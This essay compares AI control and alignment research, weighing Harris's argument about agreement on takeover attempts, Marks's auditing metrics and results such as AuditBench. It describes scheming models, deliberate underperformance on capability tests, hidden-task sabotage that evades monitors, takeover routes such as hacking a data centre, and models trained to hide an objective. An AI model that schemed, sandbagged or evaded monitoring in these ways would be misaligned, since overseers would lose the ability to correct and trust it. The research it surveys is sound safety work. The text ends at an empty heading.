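# Is AI control easier to orient research around than alignment? The argument from agreement about takeover attempts

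## Alignment, control and the claim that one is easier to aim at

AI alignment and AI control are two branches of research on the risk that an AI system acts against the people who built it. Alignment research tries to ensure that an AI system does not want to act against its developers' intentions. Control research tries to ensure that an AI system cannot cause a catastrophe even if it is misaligned and tries to. Control is the younger of the two as a named field. *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, a January 2024 essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, urged AI companies to adopt control as a standard. In April 2026 a conference on control drew 200 researchers, engineers and policy specialists, according to *ControlConf 2026* (2026), a report by FAR.AI, the research organisation that hosted the event with Redwood.

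In 2026 Alec Harris, who writes about AI safety on the forum LessWrong, claimed that it is easier to orient research around control than around alignment. Orienting research here means choosing projects and judging progress by what they contribute to the final goal. Harris bases this claim on the view that researchers agree more about what a misaligned AI's takeover attempt would look like than about why an AI would become misaligned.

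### Two reasons to trust the same agent

Suppose an AI company uses one of its own systems as a research agent. The agent proposes experiments, writes the code, runs it on the company's computers and reports the results, some of which shape the training of the company's next model. Two employees think the arrangement is safe. The first trusts the agent's motives, because it reports failed experiments as readily as successful ones and nothing in its behaviour suggests that it has any goal except good research. The second has no firm opinion about its motives but thinks it could not do serious damage if it tried, because its access is limited and its work is checked.

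The first employee relies on alignment and the second on control. Joe Carlsmith makes the same distinction in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, where he says that one can prevent an AI from going rogue by shaping its motivations or by limiting its options.

These two reasons can fail independently. The first fails if the evidence about motives is misleading. Researchers worry most about scheming, which means behaving well in training and tests in order to gain power later. A scheming agent would hand in the same honest-looking reports as a well-meaning one for as long as it expected scrutiny. LessWrong's reference page *AI Control* quotes Redwood's two defences against such an AI, which are to make sure that it isn't scheming, or to make sure that it can't get past the safety measures if it is. The second reason fails if the company underestimates what the agent can do. The alignment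 researcher Jan Leike points out in *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?* that developers who misjudge an AI's ability to defeat a safeguard may have gained very little safety from it.

Definitions vary a little between writers. Mark Xu, in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, describes alignment as ensuring that AIs "do what you want them to do". Taken literally, this would count an agent as aligned even if it did what the company wants only because it had no other option, and control would become one way of achieving alignment. Defining alignment by what the AI wants keeps the two separate. Unlike shorter definitions, Xu's definition of control requires that the people in charge be safe and still able to use the AI for productive work, including more safety research. Switching the research agent off would also make it harmless, but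 control researchers want it to be useful too.

### From motive to takeover

A takeover attempt is deliberate action by one or more AI systems to gain power that humans cannot take back. A threat model is a specific account of how a harm would come about. *ControlConf 2026* describes one that closely fits the research agent. The AI has a long-term goal, and all its running copies cooperate in seeking power. Before anyone has built a superintelligence, a version that programs better than any human uses its position inside the company to hack the data centre or sabotage its successor's alignment.

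Alignment researchers work mostly on the beginning of a story like this one, where the AI acquires its goal. Control researchers take the goal as given and work on what happens next. Harris's argument compares how much people agree about each part.

The stage of AI development matters too. Control researchers mostly focus on early transformative AI, the first systems able to speed up research greatly, which would be well short of superintelligence. Redwood Research limited its main claim to this stage, writing that companies could meet its standard of control for "early transformatively useful AIs" without any fundamental research breakthrough. John Wentworth, a critic of the field, separates "early transformative AGI" from superintelligence in much the same way in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), so the two sides agree on the boundary even where they dispute its importance.

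Some of this is already happening. Harris quotes an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. The figure doesn't isolate how much AI agents contributed to that progress. By May 2026, OpenAI had reported that it was monitoring its internal coding agents and had found several kinds of misbehaviour, but no scheming.

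One of the main hopes for control is that people could get useful alignment research out of AIs at this stage, including AIs that would otherwise take over. A control project therefore aims first to stop a takeover attempt by an early system, and then to produce something worthwhile in the time gained.

### What it means to be on the critical path

Harris states the claim in terms of the "critical path", a phrase from project planning. *Best Practice 6* in the US Government Accountability Office's scheduling guide defines the critical path as the longest continuous sequence of activities in a schedule, measured in time. Each activity has to wait for the one before it, so the sequence determines the earliest date the project can finish.

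A small study with four tasks is enough to see how this works.

| Task | Length | Can start |
|---|---|---|
| Design the experiment | 2 weeks | At once |
| Collect the data | 6 weeks | After the design |
| Write the analysis software | 3 weeks | After the design |
| Analyse the data and write up | 2 weeks | When data and software are both ready |

Data collection and programming happen in parallel. The data path takes 2 + 6 + 2 = 10 weeks and the software path takes 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 weeks, so the data path is the critical path and the study takes ten weeks.

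Now suppose the team hires a second programmer, who finishes the software in one week instead of three. The study still takes ten weeks, because the write-up cannot begin until the data are in at the end of week eight. The programming now has five weeks to spare instead of three (GAO calls this "total float"). Saving a week on data collection does bring the finish forward by a week, but only up to a point. If the team cuts data collection from six weeks to two and leaves the programming at three, the study takes seven weeks rather than six, because the write-up now has to wait for the software, which puts programming on the critical path in place of data collection.

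GAO warns managers that an important activity is not necessarily critical, while a mundane one such as staff training may be. *The Critical Path Method*, another part of the guide, adds that if the schedule omits part of the effort or puts activities in the wrong order, scheduling software will report the wrong critical path and managers will worry about the wrong things.

AI safety is far from meeting that condition, because nobody has a full list of the tasks, let alone their lengths or order. People in the field use "critical path" more loosely, to mean work that is necessary to reach the safety goal.

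In the four-task study, the software was off the critical path but still necessary; the team had time to spare on it. Under the looser meaning, a research project can be off the path in a worse way, by turning out to be unnecessary, and this is the failure Harris has in mind. For example, a group might spend two years learning to prevent a form of misalignment that no dangerous AI ever develops. The work could be sound and widely cited, yet the outcome would have been the same without it.

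Whether a project is on the critical path also depends on the goal, so two researchers with different goals can agree on every fact about the project and still disagree about whether it is on that path. In *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett (2026) focus on aligning superintelligence, and they therefore class control as indirect work, along with capability evaluations and policy. (They add that they don't necessarily think this is a mistake.) Control would be much more central for someone whose immediate goal is to get through the period of early transformative AI without a takeover.

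### The argument in five steps

Harris makes the argument in three sentences. It is "less confusing", Harris writes, to keep one's work on the critical path in control than in alignment. In alignment there is "little consensus about why exactly an AI would be misaligned", and as a result a good deal of work misses the central issue. In control, researchers have "more agreement" about how a misaligned AI's bid for power would look, and so more consensus about what work is reasonable. Put in order, the reasoning goes like this:

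1. Researchers disagree about why an AI would be misaligned. This is a factual claim.
2. So a lot of alignment work misses the central issue. This is an inference from step 1.
3. Researchers agree more about what a takeover attempt would look like. This is a factual claim.
4. So they agree more about which control work is reasonable. This is an inference from step 3.
5. So a control researcher can more easily stay on the critical path. This is an inference from steps 2 and 4.

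Harris asserts steps 1 and 3 without citing evidence. One could check both by asking researchers or reading their published threat models.

Harris's earlier post *A misalignment taxonomy* illustrates what researchers could disagree about in step 1 by listing seven reasons why an AI might turn out misaligned. Two are kinds of outer misalignment, where the objective that developers train for is a poor match for what they want. The other five are kinds of inner misalignment, where the AI ends up with a goal other than the one it was trained on. In one of these, which Harris calls precocious misalignment, a goal-seeking process forms partway through training and already pursues the wrong goal while it is still half-developed. The list alone doesn't show that researchers disagree. Step 1 is true only if they rank the seven causes differently by danger, or would draw up different lists.

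The inference from step 1 to step 2 is plausible but weaker than it looks, because it assumes that there is a central issue to miss. Harris's taxonomy allows several causes to operate at once, in which case work on any one of them would address part of the problem. Even if only one cause turns out to matter, disagreement can help the field. Seven teams that each bet on a different cause will have covered the right one between them, although six will have worked on the wrong one. The disagreement is still a real handicap for individual researchers choosing a project, since they can't tell in advance which team to join.

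Step 4 also needs more support. Two people at the company in the example could agree that sabotaging the next model's training would be a takeover attempt and still disagree about whether to spend the budget on restricting the agent's access or on checking its work. Their agreement gives them a common test, because they can ask whether each measure would have stopped the sabotage and then argue about the answer. Alignment researchers who disagree about the cause of misalignment have to settle what they are trying to prevent before they can apply such a test.

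Step 5 is the weakest step because researchers can agree and still be wrong. If control researchers all expect the same kind of takeover attempt and a real one takes another form, they will all have been off the critical path, and more confident than the alignment researchers were. The step also assumes that stopping takeover attempts by early systems is necessary for safety. Someone who thinks the main danger lies elsewhere can accept steps 1 to 4 and reject step 5.

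Harris gives the argument little weight. The post lists it among secondary considerations, after a much longer case for putting marginal effort into alignment, and ends by recommending about eight times as much work on alignment as on control. The concession is also narrow, because a field can be easier to orient around without being more valuable or easier to complete. Leike grants that controlling misaligned AI "seems pretty tractable today" but still maintains that researchers should solve alignment. The same distinctions apply in the four-task study, where the planner can be certain that data collection is on the critical path and have no idea how to do it in under six weeks. Even if the analysis software had the clearest specification of the four tasks and every programmer agreed about what it should do, finishing it early would gain the team nothing.

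## The case that control gives researchers a clearer target

Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said in an April 2024 interview with Daniel Filan, *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*, that it is "easier to imagine specifically what goes wrong" in control than in alignment. Mark Xu, who was then working on alignment, argued for the same view more fully that year.

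Xu guessed that the best split of researchers between the two fields was close to even, and that an alignment researcher reading the post had about a 45% chance of doing more good by switching to control. Anyone trying to prevent scheming soon runs into unsettled questions, such as what deception in an AI is, how likely it is and when it will appear. Much of Xu's argument is that control researchers can assume answers to these questions and proceed. They suppose that the AI is hostile and has certain abilities, set up a plausible situation and work through what the AI could do.

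Suppose one employee at the company with the AI research agent puts the chance that the agent is scheming at 5% and another puts it at 60%. They will disagree about how much the company should spend on precautions. But they can design the same test of whether the agent could sabotage the next model's training, and interpret the result the same way, because they both assume a hostile motive for the test. If they were trying to make scheming less likely, they would first have to work out what causes it.

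Xu adds that, for the same reason, control research may be easier to hand over to AIs and easier to do "during crunch time", the short, hurried period when dangerous systems first arrive.

### Borrowing from security

Control researchers can also draw on a lot of earlier work, because organisations have long had to stop their own staff from stealing data or leaking secrets, a problem security professionals call the insider threat. Xu gives the example of a hedge fund that protects its trading strategies only by interviewing carefully and being a fun place to work, while letting employees take the strategies home on a USB stick. Other funds would think this idiotic. A sensible fund would check whether its people wanted to steal and also make stealing difficult.

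In a talk titled *AI Control*, Shlegeris uses Google as an example. He says that Google assumes some of its employees are compromised, rather than relying on never hiring a spy, and considers it unacceptable for any one employee to be able to read a customer's email. In *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care*, Shlegeris (2025) presented the comparison to security professionals and told them that future AIs should count as potential insider threats.

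If the comparison holds, people outside the field could judge control proposals. Xu thinks a successful proposal would include an argument that established security professionals might find convincing if they thought about it. Many alignment proposals depend on disputed assumptions about how minds or training processes work, and Xu doubts that any comparable profession exists to vouch for them.

Security professionals may be less useful as judges than Xu hopes. Shlegeris's *Fields that I reference when thinking about AI takeover* (2024) reports that people who work on insider threats have no systematic way to decide whether their precautions are sufficient. They mostly rely on improvised checklists, common sense and a bit of red-teaming, in which a team plays the attacker. Shlegeris also thinks the computer security mindset is not very close to the one needed to prevent an AI takeover, mainly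 because computer security deals with systems whose parts people can understand one by one. A security professional could therefore probably say whether a company's precautions match normal practice for human staff, but would have no ready method for deciding whether that practice is enough against an AI.

Control researchers can test their subjects more freely than the insider-threat specialists whose methods they borrow. Steve Kelly, a retired FBI special agent, discussed insider threats with Shlegeris in the fireside chat *Control & Computer Security* (2025). Kelly said that adversarial testing works well on systems but is legally and ethically complex when the subject is a person, because of entrapment and constitutional rights. An AI company can put its agent through thousands of staged opportunities to misbehave and count what happens, whereas a bank can't spend a month tempting each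 of its clerks to steal. Kelly also described thorough vetting before employment as part of the job, alongside monitoring and incident planning. Vetting is the closest counterpart to alignment here, so the analogy supports doing control as well as alignment but gives little guidance on how to divide effort between them.

In the discussion under Xu's post, a Redwood researcher explained that the group had concentrated on "black box" methods, which look at what an AI does and not at its inner workings, because it was more obvious how to build a cautious and readable safety argument on them. The researcher had come to see this as a mistake because AI companies probably weren't going to make such arguments, which made being able to make them less valuable than Redwood had thought.

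### From motives to capabilities

Xu's points depend on replacing a question about what an AI wants with a question about what it can do. In his talk, Shlegeris explains the replacement with a formula:

P(catastrophe and scheming) = P(scheming) × P(catastrophe | scheming)

The last factor is the probability of a catastrophe given that the AI is scheming. Alignment research tries to lower the first factor, the probability of scheming, and control research tries to lower the second. At the time, Shlegeris put the chance of scheming at 35% for AIs capable enough to replace the top human experts. Suppose such an AI, if it were scheming, would cause a catastrophe 40% of the time. The total risk is then 0.35 × 0.40 = 14%. Halving either factor lowers it to 7%, so the formula gives no reason to prefer control. Shlegeris prefers control because he thinks researchers can more easily tell whether they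 have lowered the second factor.

Suppose the company changes its training, hoping to make scheming less likely, and the new agent behaves perfectly in every test. A schemer could behave just as well, so the company would still need to understand how training produces goals and how those goals carry over to new situations. Shlegeris says that machine learning is very bad at answering such questions. Researchers may not even know whether a change in training helps or hurts. Greenblatt told Filan that better training feedback might make an AI either more or less likely to act against people's interests.

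Now suppose the company wants to know whether the agent could get past a particular safeguard. It can tell the agent to try, or ask skilled people to try on the agent's behalf, and see whether the attempt succeeds. If the agent does badly, the company can train it to do better and test it again. Training largely means adjusting a model until it scores well on something measurable, which is why Shlegeris thinks drawing out an ability is conceptually much simpler than discovering a motive.

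The agent's motives can still affect the test, because an agent that failed on purpose would make the safeguard look stronger than it was. Shlegeris himself includes deliberate incompetence among the things a schemer might try. The company can partly address this by using training to push the agent towards its real level of ability, or by using human attackers, who have no reason to hold back but may not think of everything the agent would. Neither remedy has a good counterpart when the company is trying to find out what the agent wants.

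*ControlConf 2026* calls the change of question the most valuable thing about control, because it "turns safety into a capabilities question" that is easier to answer by experiment. However, one commenter told Xu that the arguments for tractability are much weaker for control methods that depend on a model's internals, because these methods require assumptions about how the model represents what it is doing. Another objected that much research, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and the detection of unusual behaviour, could serve either field, but agreed that work labelled as control had been more concrete about its threat models than most AI safety work. Some of the clarity may therefore come from the habit of writing down a specific attack, which researchers in other fields could adopt.

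The question of whether an AI could defeat its safeguards remains clear even when the answer is unwelcome. Shlegeris guesses that control techniques become "totally useless" against sufficiently powerful AIs. If he is right, researchers already know that a superintelligence could defeat their safeguards.

### Two kinds of metric

Sam Marks calls a field "numbers-go-up" when its researchers can measure their progress with a number. People who design language model architectures, for example, broadly agree that progress means lowering perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) complains that alignment researchers have no such measure. As a result, newcomers are unsure what to work on, a few senior people have a great deal of influence, and researchers may not learn whether a project was good until others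 respond to the paper. Marks considers control "substantially more numbers-go-uppy" by design. A control researcher can reasonably describe the job as making sure that scheming AIs fail to cause harm in standard test settings.

A metric of this sort might guide research now, by showing which of two techniques works better on today's models, or it might measure the actual risk later, when a company has a system that could cause a catastrophe. A control researcher who had been drawn to the field early on made this distinction in reply to Marks, and said that control's advantage was mainly in measuring risk later and was smaller in guiding present research.

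Suppose a company tells today's research agent to sabotage a test project, and the agent succeeds in 3 attempts out of 100. The company improves its safeguards and the figure falls to 1, so it keeps the improvement. Two years later the company has a much more capable agent. The old figure is now useless, but the company can repeat the test with the new agent and the safeguards it plans to use. If the new agent succeeds in 20 attempts out of 100, the company has learned something about the danger it is in.

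An alignment metric might work just as well at first. The company could count how often the agent misleads users in test conversations and see the count fall from 3 to 1. But if the later agent never misleads anyone in the tests, it may be honest or it may have recognised the tests, so the score becomes ambiguous when the company most needs it.

Marks suggested a similar explanation for the control researcher's view. Control evaluations largely test ability, so researchers can run them on each new generation of models with little adaptation. A new architecture or training process matters only if it makes the model more capable.

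Harris's *I think alignment work is more promising than control work* gives several reasons to doubt that control researchers can tell whether they are making progress. A scheming AI might use strategies very unlike the red team's, the software around it might be completely different, and the models themselves might have changed, for instance by continuing to learn while in use. A commenter replied that much of control's appeal is that researchers can run the experiments at crunch time "in the actual setting you care about", and that much of today's work should therefore go into preparing for them.

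Changes in the software and the models are a serious problem for anyone relying on this year's results, but they matter less if the company has time to repeat the experiments in the new conditions and does so. Harris's worry about unfamiliar strategies is harder to answer. The second kind of metric depends on the red team's skill, and a red team that misses the AI's best strategy today could miss it again at crunch time.

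There are already doubts about the metrics that guide control research. According to *ControlConf 2026*, most misbehaviour in current models does not come from scheming, so work on it may not transfer to the situations that control researchers are preparing for. Aryan Bhatt argued at the conference that many current techniques would become obsolete or need substantial changes if AI companies could no longer monitor their models' written reasoning. *The Changing North Star of AI Control* (2026) compares control with mechanistic interpretability, where Google DeepMind's team concluded that researchers had lost much time improving a metric that brought them no closer to their real goal. The essay discusses whether control researchers are repeating this mistake with their own standard measure, the trade-off between an AI system's safety and its usefulness.

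### What a shared step is worth

Made-up numbers can again illustrate the supposed advantage of control. Suppose misalignment has five possible causes, all equally likely, and exactly one will turn out to be real. An alignment project aimed at one cause has a 20% chance of addressing the real one, and better work on that cause doesn't raise that chance.

A control project can aim instead at a step that most takeover attempts share. One candidate is "taking over the lab". *Preventing AI's from Taking Over the World*, a draft that grew out of conversations with Shlegeris, divides each of four classic takeover strategies into that step and what the AI does afterwards. If 80% of takeover attempts would begin in the lab, whatever made the AI misaligned, a project on that step has an 80% chance of being relevant to the real attempt, four times the figure for the alignment project.

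The project also has to work. If the alignment project succeeds half the time when it has picked the right cause, its overall chance of preventing the takeover is 0.20 × 0.50 = 10%. The control project matches that with a success rate of only 12.5%, because 0.80 × 0.125 is also 10%. In this example, control has the better chance whenever its success rate is more than a quarter of alignment's. A researcher who thinks safeguards almost never hold against a highly capable AI could accept the 80% figure and still choose alignment. The 80% is also a guess, and it would be too high if researchers' list of takeover routes left out important ones.

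The assumption that there is only one cause also favours control. Suppose instead that two of the five causes are present, with every pair equally likely. Each cause belongs to four of the ten possible pairs, so the alignment project now has a 40% chance of addressing a cause that is present. Removing that cause prevents misalignment if both causes are needed to produce it, but not if either is sufficient alone.

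A method that addresses several causes changes the comparison further. The table gives the chance that each kind of project would prevent the takeover attempt if it worked perfectly.

| Causes at work | Treats one cause | Treats three causes | Blocks the shared step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Two, both needed | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Two, either sufficient | 0% | 30% | 80% |

When causes have to combine, the figure is 90% because nine of the ten pairs include at least one of the three treated causes. When each cause is sufficient, it is 30% because only three pairs consist entirely of treated causes. A broad alignment method can therefore close the gap with control or even overtake it in the first case, but it falls well behind in the second.

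Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026) gives some evidence that broad alignment methods exist. In the study, AI systems proposed training methods and data to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities. Across ten alignment failures, the strongest methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted and also generalised. But the failures were ones that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). Several of them could have the same cause, and a method that reduces all of them might not affect the cause of a takeover attempt. The study makes the middle column of the table more plausible but doesn't show that today's methods belong there.

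The example also concerns only one project at a time. Five alignment teams can divide the causes among themselves. If five control teams all work on the shared step, the fifth will probably add less than the first, and none of them will help with the 20% of attempts that take another route. Harris expects something like this, and guesses that control will run out of good ideas about twice as fast as alignment because it has a narrower range to explore.

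### What the growth of control is evidence of

Control has grown quickly. According to *ControlConf 2026*, in the spring of 2025 it consisted of scattered papers, a few blog posts and dedicated teams at the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. A year later, several AI companies were using methods like those the field had proposed. OpenAI was monitoring its coding agents, and Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had a mode in which a model decided whether to permit each action, so users didn't have to approve every command. Anthropic and Meta had added sabotage evaluations to the documents they publish about new models. These evaluations give an agent an ordinary task and a hidden second one, and test whether it can complete the hidden one without a monitor flagging it.

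Outsiders had also begun to test the companies' systems. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to find weaknesses in part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, with substantial access to its staff and infrastructure.

One would expect growth like this if control gave people a clear target. Marks says one drawback of alignment's vagueness is that the field is hard to grow, since it is hard to recruit people to work on problems nobody can describe. But a clear target could attract people even if it was the wrong one. Richard Ngo, replying to Marks, argued that it is good for alignment to be hard to grow. When a field is making rapid progress, he said, its concepts move away from those of outsiders and newcomers struggle to follow. His argument doesn't show that control is shallow, and a field can be confusing without making progress. But it does mean that the number of people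 entering a field is poor evidence about whether they are working on the right thing.

The growth also started from a small base. Harris estimates that about 5–6% of the technical AI safety community works on control, and 20–25% on what broadly counts as alignment. At established organisations, that is roughly 40 of 750 full-time researchers in control and 180 in alignment. These figures are rough, because Harris based them on an earlier survey of the field and adjusted them by judgement. If control is easier to orient around, most safety researchers have so far chosen their work for other reasons.

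Adoption by companies is better evidence than headcount, because a company has to make a method work in its own systems. But companies may adopt control methods for reasons unrelated to takeover. For example, Claude Code's automatic permissions save users time whether or not any model is scheming. Wei Dai warned Xu in 2024 that better control would make AI more economically useful and so speed up the race to build it. A control researcher replied that the additional control work worth doing seemed unlikely to have much economic value. Both could be right, since companies might adopt the profitable parts of control first and leave the rest.

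Tests like Rein's come closest to showing whether the work is well aimed, because they check whether a safeguard holds against someone trying to defeat it. Even these tests mostly concern present systems, and nearly all the main speakers at ControlConf agreed that most of the risk is still to come. The opening talk also raised the possibility that companies' reluctance to give up capability for safety, rather than a shortage of techniques, is holding the field back. If so, a better technique would make no difference until some company was willing to give up some capability to use it.

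## The case that alignment research can be given an equally clear target

Alignment may be hard to orient research around only because nobody has built a good way to measure it. Marks took this view in August 2025 and proposed a measure.

Marks uses an invented conversation to illustrate the problem. Alice, an alignment researcher, says she wants AI systems to behave robustly as their developers intend. Bob suggests concrete versions, such as preventing jailbreaks or training models not to flatter people, but Alice accepts none of them as the goal. She sees flattery and cheating on coding tasks as test cases for a general solution. A fix for one that did nothing for the other might not be real progress, and she would need to know how the method worked to tell.

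According to Marks, this vagueness makes the field hard to grow, individual projects hard to judge and a few senior people very influential. It also leads researchers to argue about which approaches deserve more investment when they would do better to measure the results. The senior people can't settle these arguments because they disagree with one another and have limited time to advise. Marks concedes that control suffers less from these problems.

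### Scoring tools by what they help an auditor find

Marks's remedy concerns alignment auditing, which means investigating an AI system for worrying behaviours or goals. Researchers train a flaw into a model and give the model to an auditor, an AI agent that doesn't know what the flaw is. The auditor investigates many times with and without a new tool. If it finds the flaw in 30% of attempts without the tool and 50% with it, the tool has raised its success rate by 20 percentage points. An auditing researcher's job would then be to "build tools which increase auditing agent performance" on a standard set of test models.

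Because researchers planted the flaw, they can check whether an audit finds it. Auditors of an ordinary model can check whether the problems they found are real, but they can't count the ones they missed.

One of Marks's examples is model diffing, the study of how two models differ. Researchers tend to try a technique on some models and see whether the results look right. Marks proposed instead testing whether the technique helps an auditor discover, for example, that a model trained on insecure code has become broadly misaligned. Researchers could then compare techniques by their scores. Marks claimed only that the measure had "the right shape", because most of the test models it needed did not yet exist.

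Auditing is also only one part of alignment. A company can learn from a good audit that its training has gone wrong, but it still has to work out how to train the next model differently.

### From four teams to an automated auditor

The proposal grew out of an exercise described in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Reward models grade a chatbot's answers during training, and Anthropic's researchers invented 52 errors that they might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. The researchers taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It then exploited the other five as well. Nothing connected the 52 behaviours except the belief that reward models favour them, so the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general objective of pleasing its graders.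 They also trained it never to admit to this objective.

Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model, three of them with a sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, each team was told of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with training data succeeded.

The best team found the decisive training documents after one researcher spent 90 minutes using an interpretability tool. This surprised Anthropic at first, but it later turned out that an ordinary semantic search of the training data with the same query worked equally well. Anthropic advised against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and noted that a real misaligned model might not come with a small set of documents explaining what is wrong with it.

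People who know the answer can't play again, so a game with human auditors can't serve as a routine measure. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a version with AI auditors, which can start afresh as often as researchers like. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time, and many agents working in parallel and pooling their findings solved it 42% of the time. These results may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic had used the same game to develop them and had no second game of the same quality to test them on. Marks estimated that the test model had taken 8 to 12 person-months to build, but that another would take one and a half to three.

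### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger set of 56 test models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Some models flatter the user, some subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests, and some give only positive feedback to people from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

The researchers made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of implanting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. They implanted it with either example conversations that demonstrate it or fictional documents that describe it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts without the training against confession, and on about 2% with the stronger form of that training.

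The researchers compared 13 configurations of the automated auditor, one that could only chat with the model and 12 that each added a different tool. With 16 attempts per model, they ran 11,648 investigations. An attempt succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

| What the auditor had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
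| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing a given opening, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools take the model out of its usual role as an assistant by having it continue plain text, write the user's side of a conversation, or finish an answer that somebody else has begun. Without the helper, a second AI model that supplies many varied prompts, these techniques were no better than chat. Tools that read or alter the model's internals did worse than the best prompting tools. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models but gave little or no help on the others.

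Some individual effects were much larger than these averages. In one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. A commenter on Marks's post had predicted this pattern, expecting most methods to score near 0% or near 100% on any given test model. The commenter therefore cared more about finding methods that plainly solve part of the problem than about raising an average by a few points. Marks replied that he probably took the continuous score more seriously than the commenter did.

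Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools which produced accurate evidence often failed to help the auditor. Some went unused. The auditor never tried text completion in two-thirds of the attempts that offered it without a helper. Other tools distracted the auditor. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor pursued these false leads. In other cases, the auditor couldn't interpret good evidence. One test model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. An interpretability tool picked up signs of competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

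Anyone who tested these tools in isolation would have overrated them, which is a good reason to score the auditor's success instead, as Marks suggested. But that score also depends on the auditor, which in AuditBench was Claude Haiku 4.5. A more capable agent might get more out of a tool that Haiku underused.

### Rising scores

Other researchers soon tried to improve on these results. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that gets a model to describe behaviours it has learned. With it, the AuditBench auditor succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. The lead may be smaller, because the current AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for its own best tool. On a replica of the model from the 2025 game, the add-on revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours but never the objective behind them.

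*WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, November 2026) reported an improved way to train such add-ons. The method raised the rate at which AuditBench models described their hidden behaviour by 4.7 percentage points. All three researchers work at Google DeepMind, so the test models have users outside Anthropic. But the figure measures the models' own descriptions rather than an auditor's success, so it isn't quite the measure Marks proposed.

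Researchers have also made progress on the version of the 2025 game played without training data, which the human team lost. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that translates a model's internal activity into readable text. An automated auditor with this tool and no training data found the hidden motivation 12–15% of the time. Without the tool, it found the motivation less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

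### What a realistic test model would look like

A higher score is useful only if the test models resemble the systems that people will need to audit. Suppose the company with the AI research agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is misaligned, then audits it and finds nothing. Assuming the audit never flags an aligned agent, this result lowers the chance to about 2% if the audit catches 80% of misaligned agents, but only to about 8% if it catches 20%.

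Success rates on AuditBench vary widely with how the audited model was trained. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, the best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time. On conversation-trained models with the stronger training, the average across tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which of these setups best matches the difficulty of auditing future models.

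Two researchers can therefore agree on every result and disagree about what it means. One who expects models to become misaligned by absorbing descriptions of misaligned AIs might find the text completion tool very promising. One who expects misalignment to come from practising bad behaviour in training would focus on the conversation-trained models and see much less progress. The lack of consensus Harris describes about why AIs become misaligned thus also affects the choice of test models. Marks asked people with "detailed threat models" of how misaligned models arise to help build new tests, but those people disagree with each other about how misalignment arises.

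How researchers train a test model can greatly affect how well interpretability tools work on it, even when the resulting behaviour is the same. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Interpretability tools still worked much better on some models than on others, and often did worse when the researchers had mixed the quirk into the data for one of the original training stages. That is closer to how a real flaw might arise than adding the quirk afterwards.

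In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined whether test models still behave like normal ones. In two published collections, they found that training had often made the models worse at conversation or made their written reasoning look unnatural. In their reanalysis of 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens, an interpretability tool, tended to work better on the less damaged models. Today's scores could therefore be too high or too low, because more realistic training can make an audit harder while a more normal model can make it easier.

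Marks also suggested using flaws that arose by accident. Researchers could check whether an auditor discovers that Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on tasks, or that a version of GPT-4o was so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it. They wouldn't need a theory of misalignment to build such a test. But people had already noticed these flaws, whereas a scheming AI would try to hide its aims. One commenter worried that current models hide secret aims so badly that simply probing their behaviour works very well, and didn't expect probing to work on the most worrying future systems. The three best tools in AuditBench all rely on prompting.

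A test of Anthropic's pre-release audit gives another reason for caution. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) used five models, three of them trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A human working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly, but the automated auditor alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. The two sound models let the test check for false accusations, which AuditBench's main score can't do because every model in its set has a planted flaw.

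Control researchers also have to choose realistic tests, but they can assume the AI is hostile. Auditors can reduce their disadvantage by testing tools on many kinds of model, as AuditBench does, and reporting the results for each kind separately. Researchers with different theories could then look at the results for the models they find most realistic, though they would still disagree about which tool to build next.

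### Whether a fixed measure would help

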